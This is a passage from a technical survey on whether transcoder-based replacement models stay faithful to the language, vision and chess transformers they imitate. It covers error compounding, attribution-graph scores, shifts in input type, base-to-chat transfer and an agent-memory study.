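Early evaluations of transcoders replaced a single MLP. In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues did this in GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. They trained transcoders and SAEs with different sparsity penalties and plotted the loss against L0. At similar sparsity, the transcoders raised the loss no more than the SAEs did, and their advantage seemed to grow with model size. The SAEs had the easier task, because they only had to reproduce the MLP's output, not compute it. But Dunefsky and colleagues tuned the learning rate only on transcoders, so better-tuned SAEs might have outperformed them.

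Paulo and colleagues ran a similar test in 2025 on 500,000 tokens of web text. The table gives the percentage by which each substitute raised the loss, where $k$ is the number of active features per token. A dash means they reported no value.

| Original model | Features | k | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 32 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 64 | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.59 |
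| Pythia-410M | 65,536 | 32 | 0.49 | – | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 32 | 1.50 | – | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 32 | 1.60 | – | 0.53 |

These increases are small. For a model with a loss of 3 nats, a 1% increase is 0.03 nats. The skip transcoder does best in every row. The plain transcoder for Pythia-160M does worse with 64 active features than with 32, even though extra features should help, so differences of a few tenths of a percent may partly reflect variation between training runs.

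A single-layer test is the most favourable setting for a transcoder. The earlier layers are original, so the transcoder's inputs are the kind of activations it was trained on. The later layers are also original, so its errors don't affect the inputs to any other transcoder.

### How errors compound

Suppose the original model delivers the vector $x$ to an MLP, and the full replacement model delivers $x + \delta$ to the transcoder in its place. The difference $\delta$ is the error inherited from earlier layers. If $M$ is the MLP and $T$ a per-layer transcoder, the original stream leaves the layer as $x + M(x)$ and the replacement's as $x + \delta + T(x + \delta)$. The new difference is

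$$\delta_{\text{new}} = \delta + \big[T(x) - M(x)\big] + \big[T(x+\delta) - T(x)\big].$$

The inherited error $\delta$ passes straight along the residual stream. The bracket $T(x) - M(x)$ is the transcoder's error on the original model's input, which training minimizes. The bracket $T(x+\delta) - T(x)$ is the change in the transcoder's output caused by the inherited error. Training doesn't control this change, because the transcoder is never trained on $x + \delta$. In a single-layer test, $\delta$ is zero at the replaced layer, so only the transcoder's error on the original model's input remains.

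The errors can cancel, but a small inherited error can have a large effect if it changes which features are active. In the two-coordinate example from earlier, the stream left the first layer as $(2.8, 0.9)$ instead of $(3, 0.5)$. A feature in the next layer that reads the direction $(1, 2)$ receives $4.6$ instead of $4$. If its bias is $-4.3$, it is active in the replacement's run but not in the original's. With a TopK transcoder, a feature that enters the top $k$ also displaces another.

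Attention spreads errors between token positions. Suppose a head assigns scores of 2.0 and 1.5 to two earlier tokens, which the softmax function turns into attention weights of 0.62 and 0.38. If errors in the stream shift the scores to 1.6 and 1.9, the weights become 0.43 and 0.57, and the head takes most of its information from the second token instead of the first. Its output can be badly wrong even if the vectors at both tokens are nearly right. Normalization adds a smaller effect, because an error that lengthens the stream vector also shrinks the correct parts of the next sublayer's input.

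A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) changes how errors spread through a full replacement model. The first layer's encoder reads a stream that no transcoder has changed, so its features activate exactly as they would on the original model's activations. In a CLT, those features write directly to the MLP outputs of all later layers, whereas a per-layer transcoder in layer 10 depends entirely on a stream that already contains errors from nine layers. This may help a CLT stay more faithful under full replacement, but a wrongly activated feature also introduces errors at every later layer it writes to.

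### Replacing every MLP in a language model

In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues measured how often a full replacement model had the same most likely next token as their 18-layer research model. With their largest CLT, the two matched on 50% of prompts. That CLT's normalized reconstruction error on the original model's activations was about 11.5%, with an average of 88 active features per token. A CLT can thus predict each layer's output fairly well, while the full replacement model built from it still differs from the original's top token on half of the prompts.

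Even without compounding, small disagreements at each layer could add up to roughly the observed result. If each of the 17 replaced MLPs independently changed the top token on 4% of prompts, and no later error reversed the change, the full replacement would match on $0.96^{17} \approx 50\%$ of prompts.

The 50% figure depends on how Ameisen and colleagues chose the prompts. They sampled short passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, excluding its books, and kept only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. The paper's introduction reports about 50% "of cases" without mentioning this condition.

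The confidence limit removes easy tokens, such as the end of a long word. When the original model gives one token a probability of 95%, only a large error will put another token first, so including such cases would probably raise the match rate. The remaining prompts include near ties, which a tiny error can reverse.

The researchers selected only prompts on which the original model's top token is correct, so the original scores 100% and the 50% match rate is also the replacement model's accuracy. A separately trained model of equal quality would score below 100% on the same prompts, since it would make different mistakes. Testing such a model would show how much of the missing 50% to attribute to the replacement. The selection also excludes positions where the original was wrong, which are often the least predictable ones, and the match rate there could be lower. The overall rate on unfiltered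 text could therefore be above or below 50%, although the many easy tokens in ordinary text make a higher rate more likely.

Larger CLTs matched more often than smaller ones, and CLTs matched more often than sets of per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features. Comparing at equal feature counts favours the CLT, which has more parameters and takes more compute to train. At equal training compute, Ameisen and colleagues found CLTs better on some metrics and comparable on others.

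They also compared both kinds of transcoder with thresholded neurons, which are the original MLP neurons with every activation below a cutoff set to zero. Raising the cutoff leaves fewer neurons active, and the strong activations that remain are easier to interpret. The thresholded neurons had no corrective training, and their reconstruction error was substantially higher than that of either kind of transcoder at a given sparsity or level of interpretability.

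### Between one layer and all of them: vision transformers

Tests on image models show what happens at intermediate stages of replacement. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs and per-layer transcoders for CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. CLIP processes images with a 12-layer vision transformer, which treats each patch of an image as a token and adds a class token that gathers information about the whole image. CLIP can classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification, by comparing the final class token with its representation of each category's name and picking the closest.

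Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced a block of MLPs ending at the last layer and extended it towards the first layer. As in a full replacement model, each replaced layer received the output of the ones before it. The table shows the percentage of images the ViT-B/32 model classified correctly on two 100-category datasets, with 128 active features per token in each layer.

| MLPs replaced, on all tokens | CIFAR-100, CLT | CIFAR-100, per-layer | ImageNet-100, CLT | ImageNet-100, per-layer |
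|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.65 | 61.65 | 80.42 | 80.42 |
| Last 2 | 61.20 | 61.48 | 80.58 | 80.74 |
| Last 5 | 62.08 | 61.10 | 80.44 | 80.02 |
| Last 9 | 54.84 | 56.16 | 75.36 | 76.54 |
| All 12 | 51.12 | 53.89 | 68.90 | 70.10 |

Replacing the last five MLPs barely changes performance, but extending the replacement to the early layers lowers it by about 10 percentage points. This is the opposite of what the reconstruction scores for individual layers would lead us to expect. On CIFAR-100, the CLT reconstructs the first and last layers best, explaining at least 96% of the variance, and the later middle layers worst, at about 86%. Most of these poorly reconstructed layers are among the last five, where replacement does no visible harm. An early error passes through more layers before it reaches the output, which would explain why a layer's position matters more here than its own reconstruction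 error. However, every replaced block ends at the last layer, so replacing more layers always means starting earlier in the network. Replacing only the first three MLPs would separate the two effects.

Faithfulness depends on which tokens the transcoders handle as well as which layers they replace. When Chatzoudis and colleagues used the CLT only for the class token and kept the original MLPs for all patches, replacing all 12 layers gave 61.74% on CIFAR-100 and 80.86% on ImageNet-100, about the same as the original model. They suggest that the class token is robust because it draws on features from many layers, so an error at any one layer matters less. Another possible explanation is that the class token still receives correct information from the patches through attention, since the original MLPs process nearly all of the tokens. A model with "all layers replaced" can therefore still do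 most of its computation with original components.

Unlike in the language results, the per-layer transcoders beat the CLT when every MLP was replaced on all tokens. They did so on both datasets in the table and on COCO, a third set of images, where they scored 39.54% against 39.12%. The advantage that Ameisen and colleagues found for CLTs under full replacement may therefore depend on the model, the training or the measure.

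Moderate differences in reconstruction can become large differences in accuracy after full replacement. Chatzoudis and colleagues trained CLTs with different activation functions on ImageNet-100 for a second version of CLIP, ViT-B/16. A JumpReLU CLT left 5% of the variance unexplained on average and lowered accuracy from 84.34% to 83.12%. A variant that keeps the 128 activations largest in absolute value left 9% unexplained and lowered accuracy to 70.78%.

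Disagreements between the original and replacement models can cancel out in accuracy, as they can in loss. Replacing the last five MLPs with the CLT slightly raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, so the two models must have disagreed on some images. Chatzoudis and colleagues report KL divergence only for replacing the final MLP, where it was below 0.011 on all three datasets. The CLTs were trained and tested on the same three datasets, so the accuracy figures don't show how they would perform on other kinds of image.

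### Replacing attention too

The full replacement models discussed so far keep the original attention heads. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained sparse replacements for both the MLPs and the attention layers of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program whose transformer plays at grandmaster level even without searching through future moves. The transformer represents a position as 64 tokens, one for each square. The MLP replacements are transcoders, and the attention replacements are modules called low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa.

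A Lorsa module contains many small attention heads, each of which moves a single number between squares. If head $h$ assigns attention weight $A^h_{ij}$ from square $i$ to square $j$, its activation at square $i$ is

$$z^h_i = \sum_j A^h_{ij}\, (w^h_V \cdot x_j),$$

where $w^h_V$ is the direction it reads from each square's vector $x_j$. The head then writes $z^h_i$ times a fixed output direction. Only a few heads are active at each square, so they play the role that features play in a transcoder. Each head computes its attention weights from its own query and key matrices. The terms of the sum show which squares contributed to an activation, and the substitute itself determines where to attend, instead of relying on the original's heads or on stored patterns.

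Replacing attention with Lorsa modules covers more of the network but adds another source of error at every layer. Lin and colleagues' experiments on chess positions don't measure the combined effect of these errors. To trace how the model arrives at a move, they subtract a feature's contribution from the original model's residual stream, let that model finish its computation, and record the change in the move's probability. This tests whether the feature matters to the original model, but not whether a network made entirely of transcoders and Lorsa modules would choose the same moves.

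In one chess position, a replacement network could easily favor a different move from the original. The original gives its top three moves probabilities of 35.8%, 28.8% and 26.1%, and the second is an immediate checkmate. A small shift in these probabilities could put the checkmate first, and the replacement would then play better than the original but be a less faithful copy.

### How much of an attribution graph depends on error terms

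A match rate is a strict test, because one bad error anywhere in the network can change the final token. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also use two scores based on attribution graphs, which describe the local replacement model. That model uses stored error terms to reproduce the original's output exactly, so the scores measure how much it depends on those terms.

To compute them, one takes the absolute value of every edge weight and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Let $A_{ts}$ be the rescaled weight from source $s$ to target $t$. The influence of $s$ on $t$ along paths of every length is the corresponding entry of

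$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I,$$

where each path counts for the product of its edges. Tracing influence back from a logit always ends at a token embedding or an error term, because these are the only nodes without inputs. The replacement score is the share that ends at embeddings. The completeness score is an average over all nodes that receive input. For each one, it takes the share of the input that doesn't come directly from an error term, and it weights the node by its influence on the logit. The logit itself has a weight of 1 if the graph has only one.

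Take a graph with four nodes: an embedding, an error term, a feature and a logit. The feature receives $+3$ from the embedding and $-1$ from the error term, which become 0.75 and 0.25 after rescaling. The logit receives $+2$ from the feature and $+0.5$ from the error term, which become 0.8 and 0.2. The embedding reaches the logit only through the feature, so the replacement score is $0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.60$. The error term has the remaining influence, $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.40$. For completeness, the logit has weight 1 and a non-error share of 0.8, and the feature has weight 0.8 and a share of 0.75:

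$$\frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.75}{1 + 0.8} \approx 0.78.$$

The completeness score is higher than the replacement score because it counts each well-explained step, even if the path later reaches an error term. The replacement score counts only influence that traces all the way back to the prompt.

Neither score is enough to tell how the output would change without the error terms. The table compares this graph with a second one in which the error term raises the feature's input by 1 instead of lowering it. In both graphs, the feature's activation equals its total input. The feature's weight to the logit is half as large in the second graph, so its edge to the logit is still $+2$.

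| | Error lowers the feature | Error raises the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement score | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Completeness score | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Feature activation | 2 | 4 |
| Logit with error terms | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Feature activation without error terms | 3 | 3 |
| Logit without error terms | 3.0 | 1.5 |

If a competing token has a logit of 2.0 that doesn't depend on the error term, removing the error changes the top token in the second case but not in the first. The scores are the same in both cases because they ignore edge signs. A full replacement model also recomputes attention, which these graphs hold fixed. The two kinds of measure have to agree only when every error term is zero on a prompt, in which case both scores are 1 and the full replacement model gives exactly the original's output.

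On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", Ameisen and colleagues report a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80 with their 10-million-feature CLT. With per-layer transcoders of the same total size, the scores are 0.37 and 0.78. The completeness scores are close, so errors make up a similar share of the input to a typical node in both graphs. The replacement scores differ much more, probably because per-layer graphs have longer paths and each step adds error. On another prompt, the average path from embedding to logit had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. If each step kept a share equal to the completeness score, the replacement scores would be about $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$. This estimate mixes figures from two prompts, so the close match to 0.61 and 0.37 is partly luck.

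Across 260 test prompts, switching from per-layer transcoders to cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) improved the average scores more than any other change. Adding features helped too, but by less each time. But a CLT can shorten paths by merging steps that the original model performs separately, so a higher replacement score doesn't guarantee a more faithful mechanism.

The scores also depend on pruning, because pruned nodes count as errors. For a prompt with an acronym, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 (the default settings), and 0.58 with 27. Readers can't easily interpret a reported score without knowing whether it comes from the full graph or a pruned one.

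### Training against output error

Since ordinary training minimizes each layer's reconstruction error, one way to improve the final predictions is to include them in the training objective. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe a public collection of SAEs and transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models. After ordinary training they fine-tuned a few of them to reduce KL divergence as well. Fine-tuning inserts the reconstruction into the original model, runs the remaining layers, and compares the resulting predictions with the original's. The gradient then passes back through those layers to the transcoder, which is why this is called end-to-end training. The loss is

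$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\text{KL}}{1 + \beta}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL} + 10^{-8}},$$

where MSE is the squared reconstruction error and $\beta$ sets the weight of the KL term. With $\beta = 0$, the loss is the ordinary one.

The factor $\alpha$ puts the two terms on the same scale. If the MSE is 0.2 and the KL divergence is 0.01, $\alpha$ is 20 and both terms equal 0.2. Training treats $\alpha$ as a constant when it computes gradients, so with $\beta = 1$ a 1% reduction in KL divergence counts as much as a 1% reduction in reconstruction error. Without this rescaling, the same $\beta$ would balance the two terms differently for every layer and level of sparsity.

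The KL term trains the transcoder to use its limited number of active features on the parts of the MLP output that affect the prediction. Whether it also limits how errors compound across layers depends on how many transcoders are in place during fine-tuning. If there is only one, its inputs still come from original layers, so it isn't trained to handle other transcoders' errors. Training for full replacement would require inserting all the transcoders at once, so that each receives inputs affected by the earlier ones.

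Training with a full-replacement objective should be feasible for per-layer transcoders, which McDougall and colleagues trained for every layer of five models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, partly because the number of decoder parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. Even if training with this objective succeeds, errors can still accumulate from one token to the next during generation, and a transcoder trained on the final prediction may learn to reach it by steps the original model does not take.

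## Does a result on one kind of input hold on another?

A replacement model that matches the original on web text may still fail on code, chat or text in another language. Transcoders learn mainly from what is common in their training text, and a faithfulness score averaged over similar text gives little weight to the rare inputs they handle badly. Most measurements of how faithfulness varies with the input come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), so they are only indirect evidence about transcoders.

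### How an average hides a failure

Suppose a test set contains two kinds of text. Ordinary prose makes up 98% of the tokens, and on these the replacement model has the same top token as the original 95% of the time. On the other 2%, the two agree only 40% of the time. The overall agreement is

$$0.98 \times 95\% + 0.02 \times 40\% = 93.9\%.$$

If the replacement model did equally well on both kinds of text, overall agreement would be 95%. The 1.1-point gap is easy to overlook, even though the model gets most of the rare text wrong. A reader also can't infer the agreement on rare text from the average. An overall agreement of 93.9% is compatible with anything from 0% to 100% on rare text, because agreement on ordinary prose would only have to fall from 95.8% to 93.8% across that range to keep the average the same.

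The average also changes with the mix of tokens. If 60% of the tokens in a researcher's prompts are of the rare kind, the same replacement model scores $0.4 \times 95\% + 0.6 \times 40\% = 62\%$.

Training tends to produce gaps like this because a transcoder has a limited number of features. Leaving the sparsity penalty aside, suppose one possible feature would be active on 5% of tokens and lower the squared error by 0.5 on each. Another would be active on 0.1% of tokens and lower the error by 10 on each. The common feature reduces the average error by 0.025 and the rare one by 0.01, so a transcoder with room for only one will learn the common feature. A wider transcoder has room for both, but it will always leave out some still rarer feature.

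In a local replacement model, the stored error terms make up for missing features. Suppose a user disguises a request for malware, for example by hiding it in scrambled code, and the original model still recognizes the request and refuses. If the transcoders have no features for what the model recognized, the local replacement model also refuses, but the attribution graph traces the refusal to error nodes and explains almost none of it. A full replacement model, which lacks the error terms, might comply. Anyone explaining the refusal therefore needs the replacement score for that prompt, because a good average over ordinary prompts could hide this failure.

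### What can differ between two sets of inputs

Inputs can differ in several ways, and each can affect a transcoder for a different reason.

| What changes | Example | Why the transcoder may do worse |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | From news to mathematics | It may have few features for the new subject |
| Language | From English to Arabic | It may have trained on little text in that language |
| Format | From prose to a chat transcript | Special markers can produce activations unlike those in prose |
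| Prompt length | From 100 tokens to 10,000 | Attention can bring in information from further back than in training |
| Token position | From the 300th token to the 3rd | Early tokens have little context, so their activations differ |
| Model version | From a base model to its chat version | The MLP it imitates has changed, as well as the inputs |

A single test can change several of these at once. Moving from English web pages to Arabic conversations with a chatbot changes the language, the format and probably the model version. If the score drops, the researcher can't tell which change caused it without further tests that make one change at a time.

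### Topic and language

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum et al., 2024), the predecessor of Gemma Scope 2, describes a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Lieberum and colleagues inserted SAEs into the 2B and 9B models and measured the increase in loss on different parts of the Pile, a dataset they had not used for training. The SAEs did best on DeepMind mathematics, a set of exercises, and worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. They suggest that the exercises are easy because their wording is regular, and that Europarl is hard because the SAEs were trained mostly on English.

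The result for mathematics may not extend to less regular mathematical text, such as proofs. Predicting the exercises may also depend little on the replaced layer. Reporting the ablated loss separately for each kind of text would show whether this explains the good score.

Similar breakdowns for transcoders on mathematics or code are hard to find. Some work covers multiple languages, where a difference in faithfulness could affect the conclusions. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20% to 90% of the data depending on the model. They trained CLTs on activations sampled equally from all five languages, so that the features wouldn't favour whichever language dominated a model's training. They report replacement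 scores between 0.75 and 0.8, but this range doesn't show whether scores were lower for Arabic than for English.

The difference matters because Harrasse and colleagues use the CLTs to explain why the models do worse in languages other than English. One of their prompts asks for the opposite of "men". In the model trained on 90% English, the attribution graph for the Arabic version lacks a group of features related to men and women that appears in most other languages. They conclude that the model fails because this part of its computation is missing. But the CLT might reconstruct the model's Arabic activations poorly. In that case, the model could represent the concept while the graph included it only in the error terms.

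Harrasse and colleagues give two pieces of evidence for their own explanation. First, the missing group does appear in Arabic for models trained on 50% English or less. The CLTs for all the models were trained on the same balance of languages, so the difference probably comes from the models. Second, when they added the group's decoder directions to the residual stream, the model gave the right answer in Arabic. This test is weaker because they tried a range of strengths and kept the one that worked best. A strong enough intervention could produce the right answer whether or not the model already represented the concept. Comparing the share of error terms in the Arabic and English graphs would test the alternative more directly.

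Another open question is whether a ranking of substitutes on one kind of text holds on another. Shabalin and Piotrowski, for example, trained and tested their corrected neurons on the same kind of web text. *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* (2026) describes an experiment that also tests on a different kind. It uses a much simpler substitute than a transcoder, which replaces several consecutive layers with a single map,

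$$g(h) = h + Wh + b,$$

where $h$ is a token's vector on entering the replaced layers, and $W$ and $b$ are trained. The researchers fitted such maps in GPT-2 small and a Qwen3 model on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. They then tested them on other text from WikiText-2 and on LAMBADA, a set of passages from novels. On each dataset, they measured the error in the hidden state, the KL divergence from the original and the next-token loss. This makes it possible to check whether the substitute that is closest to the original on Wikipedia is still the closest on fiction.

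A substitute fitted to Wikipedia may also learn Wikipedia's style, which could lower its loss there without making it a better copy of the original model. Comparing it with a version of the original given the same extra training would separate the two effects. *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* notes that no such control was available. The same problem arises for any transcoder trained partly on the model's final predictions.

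### Token position and prompt length

Reconstruction error changes over the course of a text. Lieberum and colleagues tracked it by token position for SAEs in the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. At all three sites they studied, the error was close to zero at the start and rose quickly over the first few tokens. After that, the sites differed:

- For attention outputs, the error kept rising but was almost flat after about 100 tokens.
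- For MLP outputs, it peaked at around the tenth token and then declined slightly.
- For the residual stream, it kept rising and levelled off more gradually.

They speculate that attention does more when there is more context to use, while MLPs mostly process local patterns such as short word sequences.

The MLP result is most relevant to transcoders, which also predict MLP outputs. If transcoders behave the same way, their error is greatest near the tenth token. Many of the short prompts that researchers use for attribution graphs end around there. An average over sequences of 1,024 tokens hardly reflects this error, since the first ten positions are about 1% of each sequence. The effect on predictions is less clear, because when Lieberum and colleagues measured the increase in loss by position, the results were too noisy to show much beyond a slightly smaller increase for the first few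 tokens.

Leaving out certain positions can also make a replacement look more faithful than it is. Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 both exclude start-of-text and end-of-text tokens from their averages. This is reasonable for an SAE or transcoder in a single layer, because these tokens can have unusual activations and are not very informative about ordinary text. But a full replacement model has to process them like any other token. If the transcoders handle the start token badly, attention can carry the error to every later position.

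Prompt length is a separate problem, because a long prompt contains positions that the transcoder may not have been trained on. Harrasse and colleagues trained the CLTs for their GPT-2-style models on passages of only 16 tokens, although the models accept 1,024. This may do little harm in their attribution graphs, which use short prompts, but it would matter to anyone who applied the same CLTs to a whole page of text.

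The Gemma Scope 2 evaluations also used sequences of 1,024 tokens. Even if the error is flat up to that length, it may not stay flat in a conversation or document of 100,000 tokens, where attention can retrieve a fact from far more than 1,024 tokens earlier. Scoring the same final passage twice, once on its own and once after a long document, could measure the effect of length. An irrelevant document would isolate that effect, while one that the passage refers to would also test whether the replacement model can use distant information.

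### From a base model to its chat version

Developers train a base model to predict text from a broad collection of documents. They then train it further to follow instructions and respond to users, which produces a chat version. Interpretability researchers often have SAEs or transcoders only for the base model, and apply them to the chat version in the hope that they still work. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), for example, trained an SAE on the base model of GPT-4o, using documents like those in the model's original training data, and then used it to analyse conversations with later versions of the model.

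*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) tested an SAE trained on the base version of Gemma 2 2B in both the base and chat versions, using the same 409,000 tokens of web text. Inserting the SAE raised the loss by 0.8631 in the base model and 0.8860 in the chat model, and the paper concluded that the SAE transfers between the two. The increases differ by less than 3%, which shows that the SAE is about equally faithful to both models, but both increases are large, so the test doesn't show that it is very faithful to either. The test also left out the kind of text that people use a chat model for.

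Lieberum and colleagues tested SAEs on text closer to ordinary use, 1,024 responses written by the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They compared SAEs trained on the base model with SAEs trained on the chat model. The base SAEs raised the loss by almost as little as the chat SAEs did, but had a higher FVU. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features, but also adds some new ones that have little effect on the next token. A base SAE would miss the new features, which would raise the FVU without much effect on the loss.

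A researcher may want to study a feature that has little effect on the average next token. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared base and chat SAEs for a Gemma model and found similar losses on both web text and responses to instructions. The paper also tested how well each SAE reconstructed a direction associated with the model's refusals. The cosine similarity between the direction and its reconstruction was 0.98 for the chat SAE and 0.86 for the base SAE. The paper describes the chat SAE's advantage as slight, but a vector with a cosine similarity of $c$ to its target misses at least $1 - c^2$ of the target's squared length, which is 4% for the chat SAE and 26% for the base SAE. That difference is considerable for a study of refusal, and it does not show up in the average loss.

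The same experiment shows why losses on web text and on chat responses aren't directly comparable. The unmodified model had a loss of 2.859 nats on the web text and 0.299 nats on the responses, equivalent to choosing among about 17 equally likely tokens on the web text and 1.3 on the responses. An error is therefore less likely to change the model's choice on the responses.

These results all concern SAEs, and transcoders face an additional difficulty. Suppose $x$ is the input to an MLP in the chat model, and $T$ is a transcoder trained on the base model. The transcoder's error is

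$$\text{MLP}_{\text{chat}}(x) - T(x) = \big[\text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) - T(x)\big] + \big[\text{MLP}_{\text{chat}}(x) - \text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x)\big].$$

The first bracket is the error the transcoder would make on this input if the MLP had not changed. This error may be larger than it was in training, because chat text and the altered earlier layers produce unfamiliar inputs. The second bracket is the change in the MLP. An SAE has no equivalent error, because it only has to reproduce the vector it receives. If chat training alters the MLPs very little, transcoders may transfer about as well as SAEs, but the SAE results can't show whether they do.

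McDougall and colleagues therefore provide separate chat versions of the transcoders in Gemma Scope 2. They made these by further training the base models' transcoders on conversations. The user prompts came from OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two public collections of conversations with chatbots, and the corresponding Gemma model wrote the responses. Starting from the base versions made training faster and more stable, and it makes the features of the two versions easier to compare.

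McDougall and colleagues don't explain why they used the model's own responses, but there is a good reason to. In a conversation, a chat model processes its earlier output to generate each new token, so much of its input is text it generated. Training on that text makes the transcoder's training inputs more like those it will get in use, and training on the chat model's activations fits it to the altered MLPs. Lieberum and colleagues instead trained the chat SAEs in the first Gemma Scope on ordinary training documents with chat markers placed around them, so the text had the format of real conversations but not their content. They also excluded the markers before the user's turn from training because those tokens have much larger activations than others.

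The benefit of the newer method is hard to judge from *Gemma Scope 2*. Unless the paper notes otherwise, its evaluations use text like the base models' training data, and its main text has no figures for how the base transcoders perform on the chat models. One could measure the benefit by running the base and chat versions of a transcoder on the same new conversations. Even a clear improvement there might not extend to programming sessions or tool-using agents if such text is rare in the two prompt collections.

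### Memorized text

Language models can recite some passages word for word, such as common software licences. The researchers who trained a CLT on a small hand-built network said in the online discussion of their work that CLTs fail on memorized sequences. They gave no measurements and said they couldn't yet explain the failure. We might expect a replacement model to do well on such passages, because the original model is almost certain of each next token.

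One possible explanation is that memorization depends on details specific to a single passage. A general feature for legal language can help with thousands of documents, but a feature for the exact next word of one licence helps only with that licence. As in the example of the rare and common features, a transcoder with limited capacity would tend to learn the general feature and leave out the specific one.

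Ameisen and colleagues' test of full replacement would probably miss a failure on memorized text, because its 80% upper limit on the original model's confidence excludes most of that text. A better test would compare memorized passages with new text that the original model predicts with equal confidence. If the replacement model did worse on the memorized passages, prediction difficulty could not explain the difference.

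### A test on an agent's memory

The highest agreement figures for transcoders in language models come from a narrow set of prompts. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied systems that let a chatbot remember facts across conversations. The language model in such a system extracts facts from a conversation (Write), decides what to do with each new fact (Manage), and answers questions using the stored facts (Read). They traced attribution graphs for each task in four Qwen-3 models, using the public transcoders from Hanna and Ameisen's work on planning.

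The replacement model was compared with the original on 50 prompts per task for each model, to check that the transcoders were good enough. Every prompt ends partway through a structured answer, so the next token is the first word of the content. Top-1 agreement and KL divergence were measured at that single position and averaged over the three tasks.

| Model | Top-1 agreement (%) | KL divergence (nats) |
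|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 98.7 | 0.0004 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 97.3 | 0.0026 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 97.3 | 0.0015 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 98.7 | 0.0012 |

With 150 prompts per model, 98.7% corresponds to 148 matches and 97.3% to 146, so the models differ by only two prompts.

These figures would be remarkable for a full replacement model, but Mao and colleagues don't state whether they kept the error terms in this test. The replacement model they define for their attribution graphs includes error terms and frozen attention, which should make the match exact by construction, but the reported values are slightly short of exact. The researchers may have left out the error terms and the transcoders did very well. Or they may have kept them and rounding caused the small differences, since they ran their experiments in bfloat16, a number format with only two to three significant digits.

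The answer affects one of the paper's main conclusions. In the 0.6B model, switching off the most important features for Manage clearly affected the output, but switching off those for Write and Read had almost no effect. Mao and colleagues conclude that the smallest model has not yet developed the circuits for handling content, and they cite the 98.7% agreement to rule out poor transcoders as the cause. If the test included error terms, that agreement can't rule out poor transcoders.

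Even without error terms, it would be easy for a replacement to agree with the original model on these prompts. In the Manage task, the model chooses among four words (ADD, UPDATE, DELETE and NONE). If the original chose UPDATE on 90% of the prompts, a replacement that always answered UPDATE would reach 90% agreement without using the stored facts. The share of prompts on which the original gives its most common answer would therefore be a useful baseline. The researchers don't describe how they chose the 50 prompts. For the attribution graphs, they used only cases that the model got right. If they did the same here, they left out the cases where the model was most likely to be unsure.

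The KL divergence covers only the 100 tokens with the highest logits. If the researchers rescaled those probabilities to add up to 1, the measure would ignore any differences between the two models on the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose the original model gives the 100 tokens a total probability of 0.99 and the replacement gives them 0.60, in the same proportions. The rescaled KL divergence is zero, but the true value is at least 0.46 nats. A gap this large is unlikely on prompts with so few sensible continuations, but it could easily occur in ordinary prose.

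The 98.7% can't be ranked against the 50% match that Ameisen and colleagues found for their 18-layer model. The two results come from different models and transcoders, and one of them may include error terms. The difference in prompts alone could also account for much of the gap. Suppose a replacement model agrees with the original on 98% of tokens where the original is more than 80% confident, and on 55% of the others. If 60% of the tokens in ordinary text belong to the confident group, the same replacement model scores 98% on prompts from that group, 55% on prompts filtered to exclude it, as Ameisen and colleagues did, and about 81% on unfiltered text. Comparing two replacement models of the same original requires running both on the same prompts, with error terms in both or neither.

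## Does faithfulness hold while the model generates text?

A language model generates text one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. When a replacement model generates text, its mistakes therefore become part of its own input, which can't happen when researchers score it on finished text. No published test appears to have compared long text generated by a full replacement of a language model with text from the original. The closest evidence comes from a reasoning model in which sparse networks replaced part of each MLP's computation, and from image generators with transcoders in some of their blocks.

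### Who writes the text?

Researchers can test a replacement on text from three sources, and each test can miss something.

| Test | Who writes the text | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | People, or another outside source | Failures on the kind of text the original writes |
| Original-written text | The original model | What the replacement does after its own mistakes |
| Free-running generation | The replacement model | Which differences matter, since the two texts soon stop lining up |

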